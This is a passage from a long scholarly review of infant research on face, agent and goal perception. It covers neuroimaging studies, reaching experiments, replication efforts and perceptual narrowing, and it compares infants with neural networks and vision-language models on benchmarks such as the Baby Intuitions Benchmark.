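The studies also used very different images. In the scanner, infants watched colourful videos of children's faces on a black background, with six clips in a row from the same category. Yan's infants saw still, grey pictures on a patterned background, each for less than a quarter of a second. The grey pictures and patterned background made it easier to rule out differences in brightness and contrast, but the display may have been too fast for the youngest infants. *Visual category representations in the infant brain* (Xie, Hoehl and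 colleagues, 2022) found that category information appears later and develops more slowly in infants' brain responses than in adults'.

The teams also analyzed their data differently. Kosakowski's team used part of each infant's data to find the voxels that responded most to faces, then tested those voxels with the rest of the data. This can detect a small face-selective area even if its exact position varies between infants. Yan's team averaged activity over fixed groups of electrodes, which could dilute a weak response.

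Alternatively, the EEG may have depended more on areas at the side of the brain, which mature later. O'Doherty's team found no category structure in the lateral occipital cortex at two or nine months, although this area responds strongly to objects in adults. Rhodri Cusack, whose laboratory ran the study, suggested to The Transmitter that infants may have to practise reaching and grasping before category structure appears there. But late-maturing lateral areas can't fully explain Yan's result, because the superior temporal sulcus is also at the side of the brain, and Kosakowski's team found face-selective responses there in the younger infants. In adults, that region responds much more strongly to moving faces than to still ones, so Yan's still pictures may not have activated it much.

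Yan and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed a face response in the youngest group, because those infants' brains clearly responded to the stream of pictures and their recordings were no noisier than those of older infants. This shows that the infants were watching and the recordings worked, but a response to every picture is easier to detect than a small difference between categories. After what happened with the scanner coil, it seems unwise to treat the missing response at three months as evidence that the brain doesn't distinguish faces at that age. It is safer to conclude that most infants' brains do so by about six months, even under difficult conditions, and that some probably do so earlier.

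The late response to places may also depend on the method. In *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026) scanned infants aged two to nine months, most of whom couldn't yet crawl, and found scene-selective responses in the regions that process scenes in adults. The responses didn't grow reliably with age. From surveys of 222 parents and carers, Kamps and colleagues estimated that two-month-olds had spent 62 waking hours moving forwards through their surroundings, compared with 1,223 hours for nine-month-olds. If this experience gradually built the response, a roughly twentyfold difference should have had some effect, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 32 infants.

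### Two people facing each other

Recognising people also involves noticing how they relate to one another. In *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, Mello, Serraille and colleagues (2026) tested whether infants' brains distinguish two people who seem to be interacting from two who don't. They showed 20 six-month-olds and 21 ten-month-olds videos of pairs of point-light people. In some videos, the two faced each other and moved closer together. In others, the researchers flipped each figure left to right, so the same two people stood back to back and moved apart.

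The team measured brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to detect changes in blood oxygen. Across both age groups, 8 of the 39 measurement channels responded more strongly to the people facing each other. These channels were on both sides of the head, towards the back, and didn't overlap with those that responded to a single moving person.

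The evidence for any single channel is fairly weak. With 39 channels, about two would pass the usual threshold by chance. The team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. A value of 1 favours neither, and the eight channels had values between 1.1 and 2.7. The evidence was stronger in a separate test of groups of neighbouring channels, which showed one reliable cluster on each side of the head (*p* = 0.02 and 0.03).

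The ten-month-olds also looked longer at the pairs facing each other, but the six-month-olds looked equally long at both kinds. As with animals at two months, the infants' brain activity may have differed between the displays before their looking times did. Brain activity did not differ reliably between the two ages, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference. The experiment also can't separate the effect of facing from that of approaching, because the people who faced each other always moved closer.

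Mello and colleagues discuss both innate and learned explanations. In support of an innate one, they cite the finding that female chicks, but not males, preferred hens facing each other. The infants could also have learned what an interaction looks like from six months of watching people talk to and approach one another. The result doesn't show that the response is specific to people, because the experiment had no animal pairs, such as two dogs running towards each other.

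## Infants and neural networks watching goal-directed action

An infant can notice that two people are facing each other without knowing what either of them wants. Goals are harder to study than faces or movement because nobody can see them. An infant sees only what an agent does and what happens next, so experimenters look for cases where the same movement serves different goals or different movements serve the same goal.

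### One hand and two toys

The psychologist Amanda Woodward published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1998. Infants saw two toys, for example a ball on the left and a bear on the right, and watched an actor repeatedly reach for the ball until the infants lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys. In one test event, the actor reached right and grasped the same ball. In the other, she reached left as before but grasped the bear. If infants remember only how the arm moved, the reach to the right should seem newer.

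Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the bear than when the actor reached in a new direction for the ball. The change of toy seemed to matter more to them, which makes sense if they had taken the original reach as an attempt to get the ball. Woodward found the same pattern at six months and a weaker version at five.

Nine-month-olds didn't show this pattern when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toy, and six-month-olds didn't show it when an inanimate object with finger-like parts grasped the toy. These controls make it less likely that the infants simply paid more attention to whichever toy something had touched.

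A 2005 variation by Luo and Baillargeon counts against the possibility that infants had learned only to link a particular hand with a particular ball. Infants aged five and a half months watched a box move by itself towards the only object on the stage. The experimenters then added a second object, and the infants did not look longer when the box went to the new one. They should have looked longer if they had only linked the box with the first object. But approaching the only object available doesn't reveal a preference, so an infant who was tracking preferences would have no reason for surprise.

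### Goals without hands or faces

Other experiments used agents even simpler than the handless box. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. When the obstacle was removed, the infants looked longer if the small circle made its usual jump than if it went straight across, even though the jump was familiar. Infants who had first watched the circle jump with no obstacle in its way looked about equally long at both, so the first group wasn't just reacting to jumps.

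Gergely and Csibra explain this with a principle of rational action. Infants assume that an agent will reach its goal by the most efficient route that the surroundings allow. If they know the obstacles, they can predict the route from the goal or work out the goal from the route. Infants may also use effort to judge how much an agent wants something. In a 2017 study by Shari Liu and colleagues, ten-month-olds who watched a character pursue two targets expected it to choose the one it had worked harder to reach.

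Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, note that other researchers have repeated the efficiency result with people, puppets and shapes, both live and on film. Csibra's team found it at nine months but not at six. They still found the effect when the agent didn't start moving by itself. *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects* describes a similar test with a circle that either started moving by itself or was pushed by a rod.

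The infants' category of agents is much wider than "human", since it includes a circle that has no face, body or skin and doesn't move like an animal. Woodward's results with a rod and a claw seem to conflict with this, and she argued that young infants attribute goals only to actions they know well, such as grasping. In her later experiments, infants of six and nine months did not attribute a goal to a hand that touched a toy with the backs of its fingers. Király and colleagues (2003) challenged this conclusion by giving the unfamiliar action a noticeable effect on the toy. Even young infants then treated the action as goal-directed. On this view, Woodward's infants attributed no goal to the unfamiliar hand movement because it had no visible effect.

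A simpler possible explanation of the efficiency result is that infants had learned that things heading somewhere rarely take detours, and noticed when the circle took one. They would not have to think that the circle chose its route for a reason. This is still an expectation about goals, but it involves much less than an adult's idea of an agent. By nine or twelve months, infants have had plenty of time to learn it from people and extend it to circles.

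### Built in or learned by doing?

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) describes three accounts of what infants know about agents. Spelke thinks infants have one connected set of abstract concepts about what agents can cause, how efficiently they act and what they are trying to achieve. Baillargeon and colleagues think infants also understand that mental states direct actions. Woodward thinks infants' knowledge consists of separate achievements based on their own experience of acting.

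Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts six core knowledge systems, including one for agents. She holds that these systems work automatically and unconsciously, function at birth, and are shared with many animals. Since the system for agents covers hens as well as people, infants would need innate knowledge only of how agents behave, not of what they look like.

The direct evidence that these abilities are present at birth is much better for some than for others. Spelke's book draws on Eleanor Gibson's experiments with a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a visible surface just below it on one side and far below it on the other. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side after a few days in the light. Their experience on the glass can't explain this change,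 because the deep side had always held them up.

The reaching experiments had no subjects comparable to these cats, because every infant had already spent months watching people pick things up. Spelke also cites patterns of activity in the eyes of fetal mice that resemble what an animal sees as it moves forward. These patterns might prepare the visual system before birth to perceive depth. It is harder to imagine how activity in the womb could prepare an infant to recognise goals.

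Woodward's account starts from the fact that infants begin to understand reaching at about the age they begin to reach. A similar pattern appears later with two-step actions. Young infants who are strong enough to pull a blanket often don't use it to bring a toy within reach. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, describes a parallel change in understanding other people, in which toddlers and older infants, but not younger infants, infer that someone who opens a box with a toy inside wants the toy. The timing fits learning from one's own actions, but both abilities could also depend on something else that matures at the same age, such as memory.

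Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) tested the idea directly with three-month-olds, who can bat at toys but rarely manage to pick them up. The researchers gave them mittens with palms that stuck to the toys, so that a clumsy swipe was enough to lift one. Some infants played with the mittens before watching an actor reach, and others watched first. Only those who had already used the mittens showed Woodward's pattern. In a later study by Gerson and Woodward, watching someone else use the mittens did not have the same effect.

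This is good evidence that acting helps, but it doesn't show what infants learn from it. Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) gave three-month-olds sticky mittens and toys with nothing in the way, then showed them a person reaching over a barrier. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer at a roundabout reach than at a direct one. They had never had to reach around anything themselves, so they could hardly have learned from the mittens that people detour only when they must. Infants without successful mitten practice showed no difference. Skerry and colleagues suggest that infants already assume that agents act efficiently, and that their own reaching helps them recognise the goal.

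Later experiments left out the mittens. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed 152 three-month-olds a person reaching for an object. When the person picked it up, infants had no strong preference between efficient and inefficient reaches. When the object changed as the hand touched it, they looked longer at the inefficient reach. The difference disappeared when the change came after a short delay and without contact. Like the infants Király tested, these infants seem to have needed a visible effect to understand what the reach was for.

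*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports five experiments with 117 infants that suggest why three-month-olds usually fail Woodward's test. In Woodward's original design, the ball is always on the left during habituation, so the actor could want either the ball or whatever is on the left. Older infants assume the actor wants the ball. Three-month-olds did not, but they learned quickly when the evidence was clear. They treated an object as the goal if the actor kept reaching for it wherever it was, and a place as the goal if the actor kept reaching there whatever it held. They did neither when the actor's movements were passive.

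Infants can therefore recognise some goals before they can pursue them by reaching, which rules out the strongest version of Woodward's account. The milder version, in which acting makes other people's goals easier to recognise, still fits the mitten results. These experiments give Spelke's account only limited support, because the assumption that agents act efficiently could be innate or infants could have learned it from three months of watching people. Neither the mitten experiments nor the later studies can separate these possibilities.

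### How far to trust these results

The meta-analysis by Kunin and colleagues covers 33 articles, including the 2013 and 2019 studies of three-month-olds. It doesn't include Woodward's original experiment or Gergely's, so its average effect doesn't depend on those famous results.

Individual studies are less reliable, because they averaged only 25 infants each. If an infant's looking times at the two test events correlate at about 0.5, a study of that size has about a 30% chance of detecting the average effect. An 80% chance would require more than 90 infants. Some displays probably produce larger effects than others, but small studies will often fail to detect real effects, and the studies that reach significance will tend to overestimate the effect's size. A single null result is therefore poor evidence that infants of the tested age lack the ability.

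The effect shrank with age, though one might expect it to grow if infants gradually learned to expect efficient, goal-directed action. However, older infants may find circles and barriers dull.

### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known failed replication in this area concerns a different ability, evaluating others by how they treat third parties. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden character with eyes trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants both the helper and the hinderer, 26 of 28 reached for the helper. The researchers took this as a sign that infants make such evaluations before anyone could have taught them much about morality.

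Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents as part of a project called ManyBabies 4. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, of whom 567 met the criteria for the analysis. Of the infants who saw the social version, 49.34% chose the helper. In a version where the thing on the hill was an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

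The percentages imply that about 300 infants saw the social version, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 55%. That range is consistent with a slight preference, but not with one close to the original result.

An updated meta-analysis, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, came to a different conclusion. It combined 181 results from 4,036 infants aged up to 32 months, covering comforting and fairness as well as helping. On average, 64% of infants preferred the kinder character (confidence interval 61% to 68%). The analysis did not detect publication bias, but larger studies found smaller effects, as would be expected if small studies with disappointing results were missing. The true average may well be lower than 64%.

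How the experimenters present the story could also matter. The preference in the meta-analysis differed between live shows and films, and ManyBabies 4 used films, while Hamlin's team had used live puppets. In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2024) keeps two explanations open. The original finding may have been a false positive, or the film may have failed to bring out a real preference, perhaps because it was too fast. He notes that the project had a very large sample of infants but only one set of displays. The second explanation would also be worrying, because many specialists had helped to design the film.

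None of this is strong evidence against goal attribution. To choose the helper for the right reason, an infant has to understand that the climber wants to reach the top, notice who helped, and prefer that character. If any of these steps fails, choices will split evenly, so an even split could come from infants who understand the climber's goal but don't care who helped.

### The same scenes for infants and networks

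Infants and AI systems usually take such different tests that their results can't be compared directly. Gandhi and colleagues designed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) so that both could watch the same films. Each film shows an overhead view of simple shapes, without eyes or limbs, moving among obstacles and objects. The viewer first sees eight films in which an agent behaves consistently, then two test films, one with an expected ending and one with an unexpected one. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier films, so a viewer who only compares pictures should find it less surprising than the expected one.

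Stojnić and colleagues tested 11-month-olds over Zoom, with their carers' eyes closed. In a first experiment, with 24 infants per task, infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in both tasks they saw. A second experiment tested all six tasks with 47 to 49 infants each:

| Task | Ending that should be more surprising | Did infants look longer at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent goes to a different object in the old place | Yes (*p* = 0.049) |
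| Efficient agent | The agent makes its old detour after the obstacles have changed | Yes (*p* = 0.008) |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that always made needless detours makes another | Not reliably (*p* = 0.119) |
| Multi-agent | The original agent, not a newcomer, goes to a different object | No (*p* = 0.071, in the opposite direction) |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent goes to a different object although it could reach its usual one | No (*p* = 0.891) |
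| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key that it no longer needs | No (*p* = 0.853) |

The two successes, on goals and efficiency, match the experiments by Woodward and Gergely, and infants achieved them while watching from a bird's-eye view, which they rarely have of anything. The efficiency result is stronger. The goal result only just reached significance, but it did so in both experiments (*p* = 0.040 in the first).

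The four failures are hard to interpret because, with about 48 infants, each task had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the average size in Kunin's meta-analysis. Some tasks also had design flaws. The newcomer in the multi-agent task first appeared in the "expected" ending, which probably made that ending more interesting. The key was a tool the infants had never used, and infants in earlier studies understood such tools better after handling them. Failure with the key would therefore fit Woodward's account, while more successes might be expected if infants have the connected set of concepts Spelke proposes. But with so little chance of detecting an effect, the four failures aren't enough to choose between the two accounts.

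### How a network shows surprise

The researchers used a network's prediction errors in place of an infant's looking time. The network receives the eight earlier films and then predicts each step of a test film. Its "surprise" score for that film is its largest error on any step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 during the expected ending and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 during the unexpected one. Its surprise scores are then 0.3 and 0.7, and it passes because the unexpected ending has the higher score. A network that guesses at random passes half the time. Gandhi and colleagues used the largest error because other measures, such as the average error, consistently gave the networks lower test scores.

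They tested three networks based on ToMnet, an earlier design meant to infer an agent's character from its behaviour. Two predicted the agent's next movement and one predicted the next frame of the film. The networks first trained on 28,000 episodes, all with expected endings. These episodes included the elements of the test but not the full combination. For example, they showed agents consistently choosing one of two objects, but only when both were right beside them. To pass, a network had to combine this with what it had learned from other episodes about how agents move around.

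All three networks learned the training tasks but failed the test of goals. One scored 26%, well below chance, because it had learned to predict that the agent would go to the same place as before. An infant who tracked only the arm's direction in Woodward's experiment would make the same error. The other two scored about 48%. They tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before.

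The networks did very well on efficient movement, scoring 93% to 99% on the test closest to Gergely's. Agents in the training films always moved efficiently, which makes these scores less impressive. Still, the results show that a learner can come to expect efficient movement by watching, without an innate principle of rational action. Infants may or may not learn it the same way.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured how closely each network's responses matched the infants' across all six tasks. None matched as well as a hypothetical viewer that was never surprised. But the infants had shown no reliable difference on four of the six tasks, so such a viewer was bound to match them fairly well, and a system that passed all six tasks would also have been a poor match. The goal task, which the infants passed and the networks didn't, is stronger evidence of a difference between infants and networks.

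### Better learners and built-in assumptions

Later systems did better, for different reasons. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers are good at relating separate parts of their input. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) trained another transformer to predict frames from the raw films.

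Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, instead built in the assumption that agents have goals and usually pursue them efficiently. Models of this kind infer goals from actions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want a ball or a bear, and it takes a step that it would take 60% of the time if it wanted the ball and 10% of the time if it wanted the bear. The probability that it wants the ball is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. Each further step updates this probability.

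Li and colleagues collected the scores of all these systems:

| BIB task | Three earlier networks | Hein and Diepold | Li and colleagues | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is an object, not a place | 26–48% | 82% | 74% | 99.7% |
| Goals belong to particular agents | 48–50% | 49% | 50% | 99% |
| Efficient route | 93–99% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Agent that was inefficient before | 50–73% | 30% | 80% | 97% |
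| Fetching a key only when needed | 47–63% | 82% | 21% | 99.7% |

The improvement on the first task matters to the dispute about innate knowledge because neither transformer had a built-in idea of an agent. The earlier networks' failure therefore doesn't show that a learner needs one; those networks were probably just weaker learners. But every neural network was at chance when the task required remembering which agent wanted what, while the Bayesian model was almost perfect.

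The Bayesian model's designers gave it assumptions suited to these tasks, along with the type and position of everything on the screen, so it didn't have to find agents in the picture. Its success shows that a learner with the right assumptions can work out a goal from eight examples, but it doesn't show that infants have those assumptions or where they would get them.

Li's team also wrote eight new tasks, and their transformer did poorly on most of them. In one pair of tasks, a shape either set off by itself or moved only when a spinning object hit it. A viewer should attribute a goal only to the shape that moved by itself, but the transformer scored 41% and 54%, close to chance. In another pair, it correctly predicted where an agent would look for an object that the agent had seen move (97.5%), but almost always failed when the agent had been away during the move (2.4%). In both cases,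 it predicted that the agent would look in the object's real location.

All these networks' experience was essentially limited to one small animated world. They were trained on far more films of moving shapes than the infants saw, but the infants had already spent 11 months watching, touching and being carried around by real agents. The networks' failures are therefore weak evidence about what a learner with richer experience could do.

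### Where newer models stand

Newer systems have much richer training, but the tests have also changed. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) tested 230 models that handle pictures and text on 12 abilities, many of them taken from infant research. The models did worse on the basic abilities than on the advanced ones, and the gap persisted in larger models. Those models are now old, and results from 2026 are more mixed.

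Small networks trained only on movement still have trouble working out where an agent is heading. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, published in November 2026, tested several systems on this task. The main network identified the right destination about 56% of the time after seeing the whole route, and about 36% of the time after seeing half. A guess based only on general preferences was right 12% to 15% of the time, so the network had learned a good deal from the movement. A Bayesian model given the true rules of movement reached about 93%.

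Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, showed people films of two shapes that pushed, carried or chased things in a world with realistic physics. People correctly identified the shapes' goals from 36 possibilities 78% of the time. A Bayesian model that simulated both the physics and the agents' plans came close to this accuracy overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored below people.

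Some of the hardest films for machines showed a tug-of-war. Two shapes pulling an object in opposite directions move together, much as they would if they were carrying it. A network trained on these films usually classified the contest as cooperation and identified none of the relationships correctly. Even the Bayesian model identified only 59% of the goals in such contests, compared with 76% for people.

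The most recent test of leading general-purpose models had more favourable results. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, animations of triangles that psychologists have long used with adults. In some clips, one triangle chases or follows another, and in others, one coaxes, mocks or tricks another. The models described the chasing and following much as typical adults do. Their descriptions of the coaxing, mocking and tricking scored 2.3 out of 5 for attributing intentions, compared with 4.3 for typical adults.

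The models were given each clip of about 20 seconds as a grid of 16 still pictures, while the adults watched the film itself. At less than one picture a second, the grid can show one triangle following another but not a brief hesitation or a quick nudge. Part of the gap between the models and the adults may therefore come from movements missing from the pictures rather than from misunderstanding. The test also can't show that the models learned about goals from watching, as infants might, because their training text included many human descriptions of people chasing, teasing and deceiving one another.

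## From animals in general to humans in particular

Newborns turn towards three blobs on a card and prefer a walking hen to random dots. One-year-olds expect even a circle to take the shortest route to its goal. None of this requires a category for people alone, yet infants come to treat people differently from other animals. They may have a special way of learning the category "human", such as using inherited information about their own species. Or they may form the category simply because humans are the animate kind they see most. If so, an infant brought up mainly among horses would develop a special category for horses.

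The two explanations are hard to separate because, in nearly every home, members of the infant's own species feed it, carry it and talk to it.

### Monkey faces and monkey calls

In *Is the face-perception system human-specific at birth?*, Di Giorgio, Leo and Simion (2012) showed newborns a human face and a monkey face side by side and found no preference. The two faces had the same features, arrangement and low-level visual properties. If newborns inherited a detector for human faces, they should have preferred the human one. A second experiment showed that they could tell the two faces apart, and in a third they preferred an upright monkey face to an inverted one, as they do with human faces.

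*Infants' knowledge of their own species* (2011), by contrast, reports that newborns preferred human faces to those of other primates, but had no such preference when the pictures showed the whole head and body. Infants of three and a half and six months preferred people to a gorilla or monkey whether they saw the head, the body or both.

Differences between the pictures may explain why the newborns' results conflict. A human face has bare skin around dark eyes and a mouth, so it may have stronger contrast than a furry one, and a newborn could prefer it for that reason without knowing anything about species. Di Giorgio and colleagues matched the faces closely to remove such differences, but this may also have removed some of the features that distinguish a monkey's face. The results for whole figures are easier to interpret. A newborn with an inherited template for people should prefer a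 whole person to a whole monkey, but in the 2011 study, this preference appeared only after infants had spent some months among people.

One-month-olds prefer the faces of adult humans, even of an unfamiliar race, to those of adult monkeys, but they show no preference between human and monkey infants. If they had a detector for the human species, they should prefer human infants too. Experience with adults explains the results better, though what infants learn from those adults must then extend more readily to unfamiliar races than to unfamiliar ages.

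Newborns' responses to voices are similarly broad. In *The Tuning of Human Neonates' Preference for Speech*, Vouloumanos, Hauser and colleagues (2010) played nonsense speech and rhesus monkey calls to 30 newborns and 16 three-month-olds. Live Science's *Monkey's Voice Good as Human's for Newborn Babies*, which covered an early report of the work, describes babies 10 to 96 hours old who heard a sound whenever they sucked hard on a pacifier, so how hard they sucked showed how interested they were. The newborns preferred speech and monkey calls to synthetic sounds, but had no preference between the two. The three-month-olds preferred speech to monkey calls.

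Neither explanation easily accounts for this result. Newborns with an inherited preference for human speech should have shown it. They had also heard speech for months in the womb and presumably had never heard a monkey, so they should have preferred speech if familiarity were enough. The womb muffles speech, which may be why this exposure didn't produce a preference.

The change between birth and three months is also less certain than it looks. A group of 30 has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a small preference (*d* = 0.3), so some newborns may have slightly preferred speech without the experiment showing it. In *Infants' preference for speech is stable across the first year of life*, Issard, Tsuji and Cristia object to inferring a change from a significant result at one age and a non-significant one at another. They combined 38 experiments with 791 infants and found a clear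 overall preference for speech, which did not vary reliably with age or with whether the competing sound came from a vocal tract. They suggest that infants prefer speech itself. However, they found signs of publication bias and few experiments on some ages and sounds, so their analysis could have missed a real change.

Brain scans suggest some specialisation for speech within weeks of birth. In *Neural specialization for speech in the first months of life*, Shultz, Vouloumanos and colleagues (2014) scanned infants aged one to four months. By the first month, an area in the left temporal cortex responded more to speech than to animal calls and other human sounds. It became more selective over the next three months, mainly because its response to the other sounds declined.

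The strongest evidence that infants start with something broader than "human" comes from another effect of voices. Infants form categories of objects more easily if they hear speech while looking at examples. According to *Birdsong fails to support object categorization in human infants*, lemur calls help three- and four-month-olds as much as their native language does, although these infants have heard few lemurs, if any. Birdsong doesn't help. *Nonhuman primate vocalizations support categorization in very young human infants* reports that speech played backwards doesn't help either, although it contains the same frequencies as ordinary speech. If infants were generalising from speech to anything that sounds roughly like it, backward speech should help too. An inherited template for primate voices in general would explain these results better than familiarity does.

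The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett draws the opposite conclusion in *Face perception is not innate*, where she cites newborns' interest in both human and monkey faces while arguing that babies are born without a concept of a face. But a broad preference can also be innate, and Morton and Johnson never thought that CONSPEC had to be specific to humans.

### Perceptual narrowing

Infants get better at distinctions that matter in their surroundings and often worse at others, a process psychologists call perceptual narrowing. In a classic 2002 study using human and monkey faces, Olivier Pascalis, Michelle de Haan and Charles Nelson showed six-month-olds, nine-month-olds and adults a face, then paired it with a new face of the same species. All three groups looked longer at the new face when the faces were human, but only the six-month-olds did so when the faces were monkeys'.

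A 2005 follow-up by Pascalis and colleagues tested whether experience could prevent the decline. When their infants were between six and nine months old, parents regularly showed them pictures of six monkeys. These infants could still tell monkeys apart at nine months, so age alone doesn't cause the decline.

However, infants seem to need more than exposure to monkeys to keep the ability to tell them apart. Lisa Scott and Alexandra Monesson (2009) gave families similar picture books in three versions: one gave each monkey its own name, one labelled every monkey "monkey", and one had no labels. Only the infants who heard individual names kept the ability. Infants have a similar reason to distinguish people, because it matters whether someone is their mother or a visitor, but they rarely need to tell one squirrel from another.

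Simpson (2011) summarises the usual interpretation, that infants begin as face generalists and become experts on human faces. Other faces do not become indistinguishable, though. In Simpson's own work with sheep, infants aged 4 to 6 months could tell individual sheep apart and those aged 9 to 11 months showed no sign of doing so, but adults could. Older infants may still be able to see the differences but have stopped attending to them.

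Similar effects within the human species favour the experience account, since a special route to "human" wouldn't distinguish one group of people from another. Kinzler and Spelke (2011) describe a study in which Black infants living in Africa looked longer at Black faces than at White ones, while Ethiopian infants born in Israel looked equally at both. In *Representation of the gender of human faces by infants*, Quinn, Yahr and colleagues (2002) found that three- to four-month-olds whose main carer was a woman spent 64% of their looking time on the female faces when shown male and female faces side by side. Infants whose main carer was a man tended to prefer male faces.

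These results show that experience determines which faces infants attend to most and distinguish most finely. They are weaker evidence about where infants draw the boundary of the category, because an infant may or may not group monkeys with people, regardless of whether the infant can tell two monkeys apart.

### When a horse counts as a person

In 1998 Paul Quinn and Peter Eimas tested whether infants of three and four months put people and other animals in separate categories. *The Importance of Long-term Memory in Infant Perceptual Categorization* (Mermillod, French and colleagues, 2003) describes the experiment. Some infants saw a series of horses, two at a time, and then a new horse beside a person. They looked longer at the person, as expected if they had formed a category of horses that excluded people. Other infants saw 12 people and then a new person beside a horse, a fish or a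 car. They looked reliably longer only at the car, so their category of humans apparently included horses and fish.

An earlier experiment had found a similar asymmetry between cats and dogs, which arises because dogs vary more than cats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cats in the pictures have snouts 2 to 4 cm long and the dogs have snouts 3 to 15 cm long. A dog with a 10 cm snout is clearly new after a series of cats, but a cat with a 4 cm snout is not unusual after a series of dogs. French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004) confirmed this explanation by reversing the asymmetry with pictures in which the cats varied more than the dogs.

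Greater variety among the pictures can't explain the result with people, because adults rated the humans as less varied than the horses or fish. Quinn and Eimas suggested instead that the infants were comparing the horse with all the people they already knew, as well as with the 12 in the pictures.

For example, suppose every picture has a place on a single scale of appearance from 0 to 100. The people pictured in the experiment, all standing neatly for a photograph, fall between 10 and 20. The horses fall between 40 and 60, and the car is at 90. An infant treats a picture as new if it lies more than 10 points outside the range the infant has in mind.

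| What the infant has in mind | What it treats as familiar | New person at 15 | New horse at 50 | Car at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The horses just seen (40–60) | 30–70 | New | Familiar | New |
| Only the people just seen (10–20) | 0–30 | Familiar | New | New |
| Those people and everyone at home (0–45) | 0–55 | Familiar | Familiar | New |

The people at home cover a much wider range because the infant has seen them bending, crawling, lying down and carrying things. If the pictures of people remind the infant of all this, a horse falls within the familiar range but a car is still outside it. Without these memories (middle row), the infant would find a horse new after people and a person new after horses, and the asymmetry would disappear.

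Mermillod and colleagues tested the idea with simple neural networks that learn to reproduce each picture they receive. A larger error in reproducing a new picture means that the picture is less familiar to the network. A network with no prior training behaved like the middle row, with large errors for horses after training on people and for people after training on horses. The researchers then added a second network as long-term memory, trained it on 18 pictures of people in everyday positions, and let it influence the first network's learning. With this memory, the first network's errors after training on people were no larger for horses than for new people, but its errors for people after training on horses were still large. The asymmetry disappeared when the memory network was untrained and contributed only noise.

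The simulation shows that ordinary learning can produce the infants' result without any built-in information about humans. Mermillod and colleagues predict that any category an infant sees often enough would come to include other things in the same way, but none of their three simulations tested this. They could have filled the memory network with horses and checked whether people became familiar after training on horses. Without that comparison, the simulations can't rule out that something particular to pictures of people helped produce the effect.

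*In Support of an Expert-Novice Difference in the Representation of Humans* adds that infants include cats in their category of humans only after seeing whole people the right way up. Turning the pictures upside down changed how infants responded after seeing people, but not after seeing cats. This fits the idea that infants are already experts on people, whom they nearly always see upright, and novices on cats, but it fits an inherited template for upright people equally well.

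A preference for looking at people could also make infants' category of people seem broader than it is. Suppose infants shown a person and a horse normally look at the person 64% of the time, and that having just seen one kind shifts 14 percentage points of their looking time to the other. After seeing horses, they would look at the person 78% of the time. After seeing people, they would look at each 50% of the time, as if they couldn't separate the categories. Quinn and colleagues found the same pattern with men's and women's faces. After a series of male faces, infants looked at a female face 71% of the time, but after female faces they divided their time evenly, apparently because they already preferred female faces.

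Quinn and Eimas checked for such a preference in 1998 and found none. The result with the car also counts against it, since a preference for people should have hidden some of the infants' interest in the car too. Still, the 2011 study found that infants of about the same age preferred people to gorillas and monkeys. The preference may be weaker when the alternative is a horse, cat or fish, but it would be worth measuring again with a large sample.

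If the broad category is real, three-month-olds have something like a category of animals with people as the central example, rather than a category of humans. This would also help explain why two-month-olds' brain activity distinguished animals from other things in the Dublin scans, even though the infants saw no pictures of people.

### Counting a doll and a dog

The best evidence for a special route comes from ten-month-old infants. In *Infants' metaphysics*, Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) tested whether infants use the differences between objects to work out how many there are. For example, a duck comes out from one side of a screen and goes back, and then a ball comes out from the other side and goes back. The infant never sees both at once. The screen then drops to reveal either two objects or only one. An adult would be surprised to see only one, because the duck and the ball must be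 different objects.

Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the single object, but ten-month-olds didn't. Xu and colleagues (2004) list several later studies in which infants of nine or ten months also failed. The younger infants succeeded if they had seen both objects in different places at the same time. Xu and Carey concluded that infants first count things only as "objects" and later learn to count them as ducks or balls, which they called the object-first hypothesis.

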